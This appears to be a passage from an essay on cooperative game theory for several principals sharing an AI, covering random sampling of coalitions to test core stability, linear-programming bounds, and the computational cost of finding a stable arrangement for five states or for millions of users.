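When we can't check every coalition, we can test a random sample. If more than 0.1% of all coalitions could block an arrangement, there would be less than a 5% chance of drawing 3,000 coalitions and finding none that could. This guarantee does not depend on the number of principals or on whether utility is transferable. But with 100 principals, 0.1% of all coalitions is about 10²⁷, so that many coalitions might still be able to block an arrangement that passes the test.

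The sampling method also matters. If we toss a coin to decide whether to include each of 100 principals, almost every sampled coalition will have between 35 and 65 members. The sample will practically never include an alliance of five firms, though such an alliance may be the most likely to leave. It would be better to sample coalitions that could plausibly form, such as companies from one country, and to check every small coalition. Among 100 principals, there are only 166,750 coalitions of three or fewer.

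Finding no objections among sampled coalitions is weaker evidence if the principals used the same sample to design the arrangement. With transferable utility, they could find the smallest total payoff that satisfies every sampled coalition. If this is more than the grand coalition can provide, the core is empty. Otherwise, a standard result on linear programs with random constraints limits how many of the remaining coalitions are likely to object to the division. For 100 principals, about 11,700 sampled coalitions are enough for 95% confidence that at most 1% of all coalitions would object.

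*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) estimates the core's shape by sampling its corners instead of sampling coalitions. It finds each corner by solving a linear program with a randomly chosen objective function. Once principals know what the coalitions can earn, they could use this method to see how much room they have to bargain.

### Five states or millions of users

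Finding a stable point would take little computation for five states that share an AI. They can form only 31 coalitions, so even with ten possible policies for each, Scarf's table would have just 310 columns. Filling in the table would be harder, because the states would have to estimate what each coalition could build, and they may keep their capabilities secret or exaggerate them. If payoffs also depend on how the other states group themselves, they would need estimates for 151 combinations of a coalition and a grouping. The number of policies could still make the computation difficult, since sixty yes-or-no decisions about the AI's behaviour give about 10¹⁸ possible policies.

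Millions of users can form far too many coalitions to list, but many users may want similar things. Suppose ten million users have equal claims on an AI's time, no project harms anyone, and the users fall into ten groups with identical preferences within each group. If some members of a group can gain by joining a coalition, the rest can join too, because they bring their own shares of the time and gain as much from the coalition's plan as the others. Checking the 1,023 combinations of whole groups is therefore enough. Real preferences would vary within groups, so the result would depend on how well ten groups represented the users.

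Martínez Mori and Toriello point out that hardness can prevent a public agency from confirming that a plan has everyone's support, and can also prevent citizens from discovering that they could organise to get something better. An unstable arrangement might therefore survive because nobody finds the coalition that would block it. This protection is weak if some principals have much better tools than others. A company with powerful AI models could find a profitable alliance that its partners had missed and choose when to propose it.
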